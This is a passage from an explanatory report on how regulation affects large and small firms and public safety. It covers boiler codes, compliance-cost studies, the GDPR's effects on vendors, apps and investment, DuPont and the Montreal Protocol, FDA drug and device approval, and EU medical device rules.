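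His evidence shows that they did not always try. States with larger factories adopted factory safety laws earlier, which could mean that big manufacturers wanted the laws or that reformers imposed them on the manufacturers. In coal mining, however, large employers limited the scope of the rules, weakened enforcement and pressed for rules that inspectors enforced more against miners than against companies. A large firm gains from codification only if it is already careful, and some large firms find it cheaper to resist.

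The public's gain depends on how far the careless firms lag behind. Suppose careful firms own 60% of all boilers and have one explosion a year for every 1,000 boilers, while careless firms have five. The average is 2.6. A rule that brings every firm up to the careful standard cuts the average to 1, a fall of 62%. It can't cut the average further because it doesn't change what the careful firms do.

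The gain from a safety rule also shrinks if careless firms would have caught up anyway. Steamboats had 77% fewer explosions per mile in 1853 than Langlois and colleagues projected, but only 42% fewer in 1860. The law seems to have brought forward some improvements that owners would have made later. That still saved many lives, and some factory owners might never have improved safety without a law.

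A written standard can also freeze the method it describes. The 1852 Act capped steam pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, which suited the boilers of the day but would have become far too low if Congress had never changed it. ASME has avoided this problem by continually revising its code and issuing "code cases", which permit materials and methods that the existing rules don't cover. As a result, manufacturers could move from riveted to welded drums without a new law. This flexibility has lengthened the code from 114 small pages in its first edition to more than 16,000 large ones by 2001, according to ASME. Forty-nine states have adopted parts of it into law.

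Whoever writes the standard can favour a particular method. Meier's committee had good reason to include boiler makers, who knew the most about boilers, but Parker had reason to worry when his competitors were deciding which designs were safe. The 1852 pressure test favoured no one's design because it checked only whether a boiler held. Inspectors could not test a packing plant so simply, and a firm that had to buy a second lard machine could not avoid the purchase by showing that its lard was clean.

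Writing a practice into law also requires that the practice has already been shown to work. Steamboat owners had decades of explosions to learn from, and Hartford had inspected boilers for 22 years before it wrote its standards. When nobody yet knows which precautions work, a law may require whatever the leading firms already do. The same criticism applies to state AI laws that copy companies' own safety procedures.

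## Does the cost of compliance favour large firms?

Tests, paperwork and legal advice are largely fixed costs, so small firms pay more per sale than large ones. But legislators often exempt small firms from rules, so economists have tried to measure who actually pays.

### Which firms spend most on compliance

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. They used keyword searches, language software and their own judgement to identify which of the 19,636 work tasks in a database serve to meet a rule. They then combined the results with a government survey of wages by occupation at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average share was 1.3% on their strictest definition and 3.3% on a broad one that included tax paperwork.

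The share of payroll that firms spend on compliance rises with firm size until about 500 employees and then falls. Firms of about that size spent a share 47% higher than the smallest firms did and 18% higher than the largest. In 14 million job advertisements, mid-sized firms also asked for more regulatory skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation.

The fall beyond 500 employees is consistent with fixed costs. Large firms give more of the work to specialists, whose share of compliance spending almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. The rise up to 500 may occur because small firms are exempt from rules, or because they ignore rules when inspectors rarely visit. To separate these explanations, Trebbi and his co-authors identified which tasks grew when agencies issued new requirements and which grew when agencies hired more enforcement staff. Tasks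 that respond to requirements accounted for 97% of the gap between the smallest and mid-sized firms, so exemptions seem to be the main cause.

Suppose complying with a rule takes one full-time employee, who costs $60,000 a year, and firms with fewer than 50 employees are exempt. A firm with 49 employees pays nothing, a firm with 50 pays $1,200 per employee, a firm with 500 pays $120, and a firm with 5,000 pays $12. The cost per employee is highest just above the threshold. American firms pass several such thresholds as they grow: the federal ban on disability discrimination applies from 15 employees, the right to family leave from 50, and the duty to give notice of mass layoffs from 100. The average cost per employee tends to rise while a growing firm is taking on new duties, and to fall once it is subject to nearly all of them.

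Thresholds also give firms a reason to stay small, because hiring the fiftieth employee in this example costs $60,000 on top of her wages. In France, where many duties begin at 50 employees, many more firms have 49 employees than 50.

The payroll figures probably understate the burden on the smallest firms. A survey of employees' wages misses the evenings an owner spends filling in forms, and the study leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a system. It also covers only existing firms, so it omits any business that a rule stopped somebody from starting.

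### Regulation and market power

Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, measured the cost of regulation using the government's own estimates. American agencies must estimate the cost of major rules, such as those on pollution and workplace safety, and say whether small firms will bear it. Singla found exact annual costs for 400 of these rules and used them to train software that extracted the costs of the rest, covering about 3,000 rules in all from 1970 to 2018. By this measure, the annual cost of regulation rose by about $1 trillion, or 5% of GDP. Small firms paid an average of $9,093 per employee and large firms $5,246.

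Singla compared small and large workplaces in the same industry, state and year. When regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5% at the small ones and rose by 1.4% at the large ones. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no such effect on industry concentration, which makes it less likely that some other trend caused the rise in concentration. He estimates that regulation explains 31% of that rise and 37% of the rise in the largest firms' markups, the gap between their prices and their costs.

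Those two percentages are much less certain than the basic finding. Singla calculated them by multiplying the estimated effect of regulation by the growth in its cost, so an error in either would affect the result. Agencies estimate the costs before a rule takes effect, and the software found the figures for most of the rules.

The two studies seem to conflict on small firms, which pay less than large ones in the payroll data but more in the agencies' estimates. This is partly because federal definitions usually count a manufacturer with 500 employees as small, so Singla's small firms include many of the mid-sized ones that Trebbi and his colleagues found spending the most. Singla also adds machinery to staff costs and uses the expected cost of a rule rather than firms' actual spending. In both studies, the largest firms have an advantage over mid-sized ones.

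Large firms have not always had the advantage. Congress passed the Regulatory Flexibility Act in 1980 to make agencies consider lighter rules for small firms, and until the early 2000s small firms paid less per employee to comply than large ones, by Singla's measure. Their costs then rose well above those of large firms, even though Congress had strengthened the Act in 1996. Fixed costs do not always leave small firms worse off, but small firms have become harder to protect as rules have accumulated.

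By contrast, *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) found no significant link between federal regulation and the decline in start-ups. New workplaces fell from 13.7% of the American total in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession. Goldschlag and Tabarrok measured regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in the federal code and matching them to industries. Start-ups had declined in both lightly and heavily regulated industries.

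Singla responds that studies of whole industries miss the effect because losses at small firms and gains at large ones cancel out. This explanation works for total employment but less well for start-ups, nearly all of which are small. A better objection is that the number of restrictive words in a rule is a poor measure of its cost. *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, traces the conflict between earlier studies to how they measured entrepreneurship. When it let the effect vary between industries and over time, it found that more regulation was associated with fewer start-ups. Regulation may well have slowed the formation of new firms in some industries, but it probably does not explain most of the national decline.

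### The GDPR as a test

Studies of a whole economy have to average thousands of rules, whereas the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is one large regulation that took effect on one day, 25 May 2018. It limits how firms may collect, share and use personal data, and it gives people the right to see, correct and erase their data. It applies to firms anywhere that target EU residents. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of global annual revenue, whichever is larger, so a firm with €5 million in revenue could in theory be fined four times its annual revenue. In practice, the French regulator fined a newspaper's website €50,000 and Google €150 million for breaking the rules on cookies, the small files that let companies recognise a visitor.

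Most websites use other companies, called vendors, to sell advertisements, host videos or count visitors, and many vendors receive personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used during 2018, as seen by a visitor from France. They compared the period just before the law took effect with the week after it and the end of the year.

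| Change from before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors used, all types | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among vendors, all types | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Advertising vendors used | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained the most. A site that shares data with a vendor also takes on some of the vendor's legal risk, so it has reason to prefer one that is likely to comply. This gives large firms an advantage separate from their own compliance costs. The increase in concentration did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that websites, not their visitors, made the choice.

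The changes in the first week are the strongest evidence, because three-quarters of the fall in vendor use happened within two days of the deadline. The later recovery is harder to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years and might have continued anyway. They may also have decided that they had been too cautious, since no regulator fined anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that most vendors lost market share while Google gained it. The studies disagree only about how long the effect lasted outside advertising.

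The most dramatic and most disputed finding about the GDPR comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new app launches fell by 47%. Apps that would have become popular were lost almost as often as apps that would have failed, since developers can't tell in advance which will succeed. The paper estimated that, in the long run, users would lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

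Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that lacked a privacy policy. The number of apps in the store began to drop sharply about two months before the GDPR took effect, and it fell by more than 116,000 in one day. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps by charging developers $99 a year, had no similar drop. Europe also provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue.

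The Oxford objection is strong enough that we can't safely attribute the loss of a third of all apps to the GDPR. It also weakens the estimate of the loss to users, which depends on how many new apps the law prevented. But it doesn't account for developers' own accounts of their decisions. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in 2019 and found that one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, while one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey included only developers who were still in business.

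Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect in May 2018, assuming that the two would otherwise have followed the same trend. EU firms raised less after the law took effect. The final version of the study found the largest effects on newer firms, firms that relied on data and firms that sold to consumers.

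The size of the fall in investment is uncertain. DCI's *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth* reported 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal, which together would halve total investment. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* put the drop at 36%. A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), traced part of the fall to American investors, who turned towards firms closer to home. Some kept investing in Europe by joining deals led by European investors, which made up for part of the loss.

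### What Europeans gained in privacy

The GDPR gave people legal rights against any company holding their data. Websites, including those aimed at people outside the EU, sent fewer requests involving personal data to outside companies. Apps asked for less intrusive access to users' phones, though that trend began before the law.

The law improved privacy less than promised, at least at first. Many sites loaded cookies before visitors agreed to them, and most of those that asked for consent made refusing harder than accepting. In a survey by the EU's central privacy body, 21 of 30 national regulators said they lacked the staff, money or technical means to do their job. When a site replaced several small vendors with Google, fewer companies saw a visitor's data, but Google could combine that data with much more.

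Nobody has convincingly valued these gains, so the studies can't show whether the GDPR did more good than harm. They measure the losses in apps, investment and competition, and Janßen and her colleagues say they do not weigh these losses against privacy. Weak enforcement probably reduced both the losses and the gains, since websites that went back to their old vendors also resumed sharing data with them.

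### Large firms' part in making the rules

American technology companies, including Google and Facebook, lobbied hard to weaken the GDPR while the EU was drafting it, much as established drug companies had fought the laws of 1938 and 1962. Google and Facebook's later gains show that their size was an advantage, but not that they had planned to benefit from the law.

Singla offers some evidence that large firms try to shape rules in their favour. He collected comments that companies sent to federal agencies on proposed rules between 2003 and 2018 and used software to classify each as support or opposition. Large companies opposed 64.5% of the rules that affected only large firms but supported 81% of those that also affected small ones.

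A company that objects to an exemption may be trying to raise its rivals' costs, but it may also think the exempt firms are dangerous, or not want to lose customers to rivals that can skip a precaution. Its support for a rule also doesn't show that it caused the rule, because an agency has usually decided most of what it wants by the time it asks for comments.

DuPont's role in saving the ozone layer shows how mixed a company's motives can be. The American chemical company was the world's largest maker of CFCs, and for about a decade after the 1974 warning about the ozone layer, it argued that the evidence did not justify strict controls. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal.

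In 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs. It said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments turned this into a ban.

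James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol largely because it expected to profit. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many firms could make, and brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The substitutes sold for several times as much, and smaller producers lacked the money and research to develop them. The treaty also bound DuPont's foreign competitors, which an American law would not have done.

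Other evidence fits this account less well. Early in March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused three senators' request that the company stop making CFCs. The company reversed its position within weeks, after a NASA-led scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. A company with a settled plan to profit from a ban would have had little reason to refuse. DuPont also had to share the new market, because its British rival ICI was soon making the same leading substitute.

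The public benefited greatly from the Montreal Protocol, whatever DuPont wanted. In a 2009 NASA simulation of a world without controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Legislators would have made a serious mistake if they had rejected the treaty because a large company stood to profit.

Governments can limit the profit that a rule brings to incumbents. To carry out the Montreal Protocol, the US Environmental Protection Agency gave existing producers free permits to make CFCs, in proportion to their output in 1986. Prices would rise as the permitted amount shrank, and the agency expected permit holders to gain billions of dollars. Congress responded with a tax on CFCs, which began in 1990 at $1.37 a pound. The tax took back much of the windfall and gave buyers another reason to switch by making CFCs more expensive.

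### Helping small firms without weakening the rule

Exempting small firms is the simplest remedy, but it can sacrifice the most safety. If small firms make 10% of an industry's products but cause three times as much harm per product as large ones, they cause a quarter of all the harm, and exempting them gives up a quarter of what the rule could achieve. Small firms may well be riskier, because a firm with few assets has less to lose from a lawsuit. An exemption makes more sense where the danger grows with the size of the firm. The failure of a village bank hurts far fewer people than the failure of a national one, so there is good reason to require less of the village bank.

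The GDPR shows how hard it is to write an exemption that helps small firms and still protects the public. Firms with fewer than 250 employees need not keep detailed records of how they use personal data, but only if they use it occasionally. An app developer with three employees uses personal data every day, so it must still keep the records. In 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees and requiring firms below it to keep records only where their use of data is likely to put people at high risk, which would make the duty depend more on risk than on firm size.

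Giving small firms extra time to comply reduces safety less than exempting them permanently. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting gases ten more years to comply. China and India produced more of the gases during that time, but the delay helped persuade them to join, and both later stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses.

Sharing testing facilities can cut small firms' costs without lowering the standard. The $5 million test cost a large firm $5 a unit and a small one $50. If $4 million of that pays for a laboratory and its staff, ten small firms could share the laboratory for $400,000 each and spend $1 million each on testing their own products. The cost to each would fall from $50 a unit to $14. In the 1930s the American government tested aircraft makers' designs in its own wind tunnels, which few makers could have afforded to build.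 Sharing does little for costs that are specific to one product, such as documenting its design. A private laboratory that competes for customers may also be tempted to be lenient with them.

A public subsidy can close the rest of the gap. If the government paid $4.5 million towards each small firm's test, the small firms would pay the same $5 a unit as the large one, and all the products would still face the same test. Subsidising ten firms would cost taxpayers $45 million, including money spent on products that failed or sold poorly. If the government instead lent the money and collected repayments from sales, it would lose money only on the failures. A firm confident in its product would accept those terms, while one that only wanted the subsidy would have less reason to apply.

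## What approval before sale gains and loses: drugs and medical devices

Few of the tests that governments require cost more than those drug companies must run. Economists and doctors have studied American drug approval since the 1960s, so there is unusually detailed evidence of what the public gains and loses when a regulator must approve a product before it can be sold.

### How the United States came to approve drugs

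In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had tested the mixture's flavour but not its safety. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law then required companies to test medicines before selling them. The FDA could seize the stock only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not.

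Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it unless the agency objected. The FDA had at most 180 days to object, according to Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973).

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry. Witnesses described companies that patented slight variations on existing drugs, charged high prices for them and promoted them with exaggerated claims. Kefauver wanted companies to prove that their drugs worked, but Peltzman doubts that Congress would have agreed without thalidomide. The FDA had kept that drug off the market under the 1938 Act, but the company that wanted to sell it had already given it to American doctors for experimental use, and the public learned how loosely the law controlled such trials.

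The 1962 amendments gave the FDA power over tests on people and removed the time limit that had let companies start selling a drug when the agency was slow. They also required proof that a drug worked, which was the law's most demanding new requirement even though a safety scare had prompted it. Effectiveness is related to safety because a patient who takes a useless drug may go without one that would have helped.

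Companies now test most new drugs in three phases. In the first, a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose. In the second, researchers look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. In the third, they assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, and compare the results. The FDA then decides whether to approve the drug and can require more studies after approval.

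### The fall in new drugs after 1962

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug whose active ingredient nobody has sold before. Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared without the 1962 amendments. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect to sell more, and fewer when many are already available. He fitted an equation based on these assumptions to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to project about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He therefore attributed the whole fall, about 25 drugs a year, to the amendments.

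Peltzman then found that the missing drugs would have been worth much more to patients than the money they no longer wasted on useless ones. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug spending, and he reached the same conclusion when he used experts' ratings of each drug instead of the market's valuation.

The study's weakest part is the prediction of 41 drugs a year, which rests on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation explains that drop and predicts a recovery. If the number had stayed at 27, the law would have reduced the number of new drugs by about 11 a year rather than 25. Chemists may also have made the easiest discoveries already, and thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law.

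Britain offers a rough check on Peltzman's estimate because its companies faced the same science and the same scare, but the safety checks it introduced for new drugs after thalidomide were voluntary. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. Peltzman's equation implies a fall of 66% for those later years. He thought the British comparison understated the damage, because the American law would also have discouraged some projects at British companies that hoped to sell in America. The comparison could also overstate the damage if American companies responded to the law by launching drugs in Britain first, since American patients would still have got those drugs later.

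Either way, the law probably removed a large share of new drugs, but it is harder to tell which ones. The FDA reviewed drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and eventually judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. This suggests that Kefauver's witnesses were right about the scale of the problem, though many of these products were copies or combinations and may have sold poorly. Peltzman's paper also leaves out safety, so it doesn't count any poisonings the law prevented.

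The rules hurt small firms more than large ones. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as the rules raised the cost and risk of research. In 1990 Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA rules had cut research productivity drastically at small firms. Large firms suffered a moderate fall, but their extra sales from weaker competition more than made up for it. This is an example of what Salop and Scheffman described, a costly rule that raises some firms' profits, although the established companies had opposed the law.

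### Faster review and its price

By the late 1980s the FDA was taking more than two years to review a typical application. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying fees that the agency used to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to decide most applications by a deadline. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the 2008 targets as ten months for 90% of new drugs and six months for priority ones. The fees also raise the worry that an agency may go easy on companies that pay it.

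Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the acts' fees and deadlines, with most of the effect coming in the first five years.

Patients got effective drugs sooner. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that this saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They based their estimate of the harm on drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons, which gave an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 years of life lost. On these figures, the benefit was at least three times the harm. They published a later version as *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008).

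The estimate of harm may be much too low. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and his co-authors estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If a quarter of the people in the lower estimate died ten years early, Vioxx alone took 220,000 years of life, nearly four times the supposed upper limit. But faster review caused this loss only if a slower review would have kept the drug off the market, and the results of the first large trial to show the danger were published in 2000, the year after approval.

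Better evidence of a downside comes from drugs approved just before a deadline. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the FDA's strongest warning label. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 28. FDA officials then found errors in the data, which the researchers corrected. Carpenter and other colleagues reported the same pattern in a 2012 study.

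Approvals clustered just before the deadlines, which suggests that reviewers were hurrying. If so, the gains and the harm came partly from different features of the law. More reviewers could shorten the wait without making anyone rush, whereas a fixed deadline can force them to decide before they have settled their doubts.

### How much false approval to accept

A drug trial compares the average result of patients who take the drug with that of patients who don't. Chance alone produces some difference, so statisticians divide the observed difference by the random variation they would expect. By convention the result, called a z-score, must exceed 1.96, which a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of doing.

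In a 2015 working paper, Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo calculated the cut-off that would do the least harm for each disease. They published a later version with Leah Isakov in 2019. They measured harm on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. They set the harm to each patient from approving a useless drug at 0.07, the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment. They set the harm to each patient from rejecting an effective drug at the severity of the disease, which they estimated from deaths and disability in the United States in 2010. This was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assumed that, before the trial, each drug was as likely to work as not.

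Let *S* be the harm to each patient from side effects, *M* the harm from missing an effective drug, and *d* the average z-score that an effective drug would reach in a trial of a given size. Their assumptions imply that the best cut-off for that trial is

*z* = *d*/2 − ln(*M*/*S*)/*d*

A useless drug scores zero on average and an effective one scores *d*. If approving a useless drug does as much harm as rejecting an effective one, the best cut-off for approval is *d*/2, halfway between the two averages. The more harm it does to reject an effective drug, the lower the cut-off should be.

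For pancreatic cancer, *M* is about ten times *S*. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.83. The formula gives a cut-off of 1.42 − 0.82, or 0.60, close to the reported 0.587. For prostate cancer, *M* is smaller than *S*, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group, and *d* is about 4.34. The cut-off is 2.25, slightly above half of *d*, and a useless drug would pass 1.2% of the time. The best trial for pancreatic cancer is smaller because patients die while researchers recruit more people.

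The lower cut-off makes a large difference in pancreatic cancer, even with the same trial and the same patients.

| Pancreatic cancer, 1,027 patients per group | Usual cut-off (1.96) | Best cut-off (0.587) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 2.5% | 27.9% |
| Chance of rejecting an effective drug | 19% | 1.2% |
| Expected harm per patient after the decision | 0.069 | 0.014 |

The usual cut-off causes about five times as much harm. In prostate cancer, raising the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.25 reduces expected harm by only about a fifth, because both mistakes are already rare and fairly mild.

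The optimal chance of approving a useless drug was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3% for diabetes. For HIV/AIDS it was 2.8%, almost the same as the conventional level, because effective treatment existed by 2010. The same calculation would have given a much higher figure in the 1980s, when patients with AIDS were demanding faster approval. In the published version, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

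The answer depends heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs work. If only one in ten did, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would fall from about 28% to about 8%, with the trial size unchanged. A lenient threshold might also reduce the share that work, because companies would have more reason to submit doubtful drugs. The calculation also ignores what patients and insurers would spend on drugs that don't work. There is still a case for a looser threshold in deadly diseases, but these objections make the exact number unreliable.

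### The FDA's changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has usually wanted two successful trials, a much stricter standard than the 2.5% figure alone. A useless drug would pass both once in 1,600 attempts. In February 2026 two of the agency's leaders, Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial would become the default. A useless drug would pass a single trial once in 40 attempts, although reviewers can also ask for supporting evidence.

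The FDA already approved many drugs for cancer and rare diseases based on one trial, so the new default matters most for common, milder conditions. For diabetes, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated a threshold of 1.3%, which makes a single trial slightly too lenient and two far too strict. But their model assumes that every trial is sound, and a second trial also guards against a first one that was badly designed or dishonestly run.

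To speed up review, the agency also announced in June 2025 that it would give vouchers to companies whose products serve national priorities, promising them a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. The evidence on deadlines is a reason to watch these approvals closely. The vouchers also let officials hand out something very valuable at their discretion, the kind of power that Stigler expected industries to seek.

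In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine the results of a trial with earlier evidence to calculate how likely it is that a drug works. A company could use results in adults, for example, to reduce the number of children it needs to test. These methods could also let the FDA vary the standard of proof with the disease, but the guidance is cautious about this. The first approach proposed in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) is to calibrate the trial to the usual rate of false approval.

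### Being first with a new kind of device

Since 1976 the FDA has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of low-risk Class I devices, such as hospital beds, mostly just register their factories. A Class II device usually has to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Class III devices, which include most entirely new types, generally need clinical evidence. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms, which reported spending an average of $24 million to get a Class II device through the FDA and $75 million for a Class III device.

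Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of device spent 34% longer in review than those that followed, an extra 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. She estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. By contrast, earlier studies of drugs had found that early entrants get approval faster, as they do in Carpenter's model.

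The technology's novelty had little to do with the wait. Reviews became shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines for that type of device, so much of the pioneer's delay seems to come from working out what evidence the regulator wants. The first firm does this work and its rivals benefit from it. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers. A regulator could publish its requirements early to reduce the pioneer's disadvantage without accepting weaker evidence.

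### Lighter rules for familiar devices

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class as evidence about it accumulates. Rogers compared device types that the agency reclassified with similar ones it did not, using four decades of records.

When devices such as soft contact lenses moved from Class III to the less strict Class II, patents and applications to the FDA rose by roughly 140% to 340%, depending on the comparison group. The number of first-time entrants to the device business rose sevenfold, but from only one firm every ten years for each type of device. Firms with the least FDA experience increased their applications by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. The stricter rules had evidently kept out many small newcomers.

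When devices such as ventilator tubing moved from Class II to Class I, the response was smaller. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. The price of procedures that used these devices fell by 32%, or by about 13% in the estimate that relied on experts to match devices to procedures by hand.

Critics of deregulation would expect more injuries. In the moves from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no consistent change in serious incidents, though one estimate suggested more hospitalisations. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, the economist Matthew Fiedler described those results, from an earlier version of the paper, as mixed and somewhat noisy. The results don't show that the lighter rules were safe. In the moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61–71%.

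Rogers's explanation is that a maker that had followed the Class II rules could often use this as a defence in court, and lost that protection when the device moved to Class I, so it had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved mainly at larger firms, which have more to lose in a lawsuit, as Shavell's theory predicts. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices, whose makers had no such protection to lose, and the devices' safety didn't change. In these cases, removing approval improved safety mainly where it exposed firms to liability that they could afford to pay. Rogers suggests compulsory insurance for firms that couldn't.

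Rogers also estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II no longer makes serious incidents worse once the type is about 30 years old. For moves from Class II to Class I, the age is about 63 years. More than 80% of current Class III types are over 30 years old. But the FDA chose device types it thought it could safely reclassify, so the others might fare worse, and reclassifying every type at 30 years would go well beyond the evidence.

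Utah is testing a much quicker way to loosen checks. In October 2026 it began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that month. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision after it is made for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

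Moving in stages limits the harm from an early mistake, but 500 patients are too few to reveal rare ones. If the AI made no serious errors in the first 500 cases, the state could be 95% confident only that its serious error rate is below about 1 in 170 patients. That is probably good enough for the short list of creams and gels the AI can choose from, but it would not be for a drug that can kill.

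### Europe's stricter rules for devices

While the FDA was moving some devices to lighter rules, the European Union was tightening its rules. The older European system was faster than the American one and required less evidence. Confidence in it fell after French officials discovered in 2010 that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took effect in 2021, required more clinical evidence and closer monitoring after sale. Private organisations called notified bodies check and certify higher-risk devices.

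*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared the American and European systems using coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open blocked arteries. Doctors appeared to learn valuable information from the stricter American tests. The study concluded that American policy was close to the best balance between information and delay, and that Europe would gain from more testing.

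The new regulation has worked badly. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, cite an industry survey in which certification took an average of 19 to 22 months. Large companies typically waited about six months before the review began, and about four more for the certificate after the reviewer recommended approval. There were too few notified bodies for the number of devices that needed new certificates. Some manufacturers withdrew products with low profit margins instead of paying to certify them again, so patients can lose useful devices that no official has rejected.

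In a separate survey, manufacturers said they increasingly seek their first approval outside the EU. Delay also uses up patent life, since a patent runs from the date of filing. Azamatov and colleagues cite an economic model in which three more years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development aimed at Europe by 5.6% to 13.5%. Most of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in lighter rules. Nobody yet has good figures on how many injuries the regulation has prevented, because the EU made registration in its public database of devices compulsory only in May 2026.

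The EU first responded by postponing the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision with time limits for certification and a faster route for breakthrough devices. The Commission expects the revision to save €3.3 billion a year, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025), but did not carry out a full impact assessment.

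The European Parliament's health committee has backed the proposal with some changes (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). In *Medizinprodukte*, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warns that the member states' version would leave safety gaps because it would reduce independent checks. The association's members earn money from such checks, but the warning may still be right.

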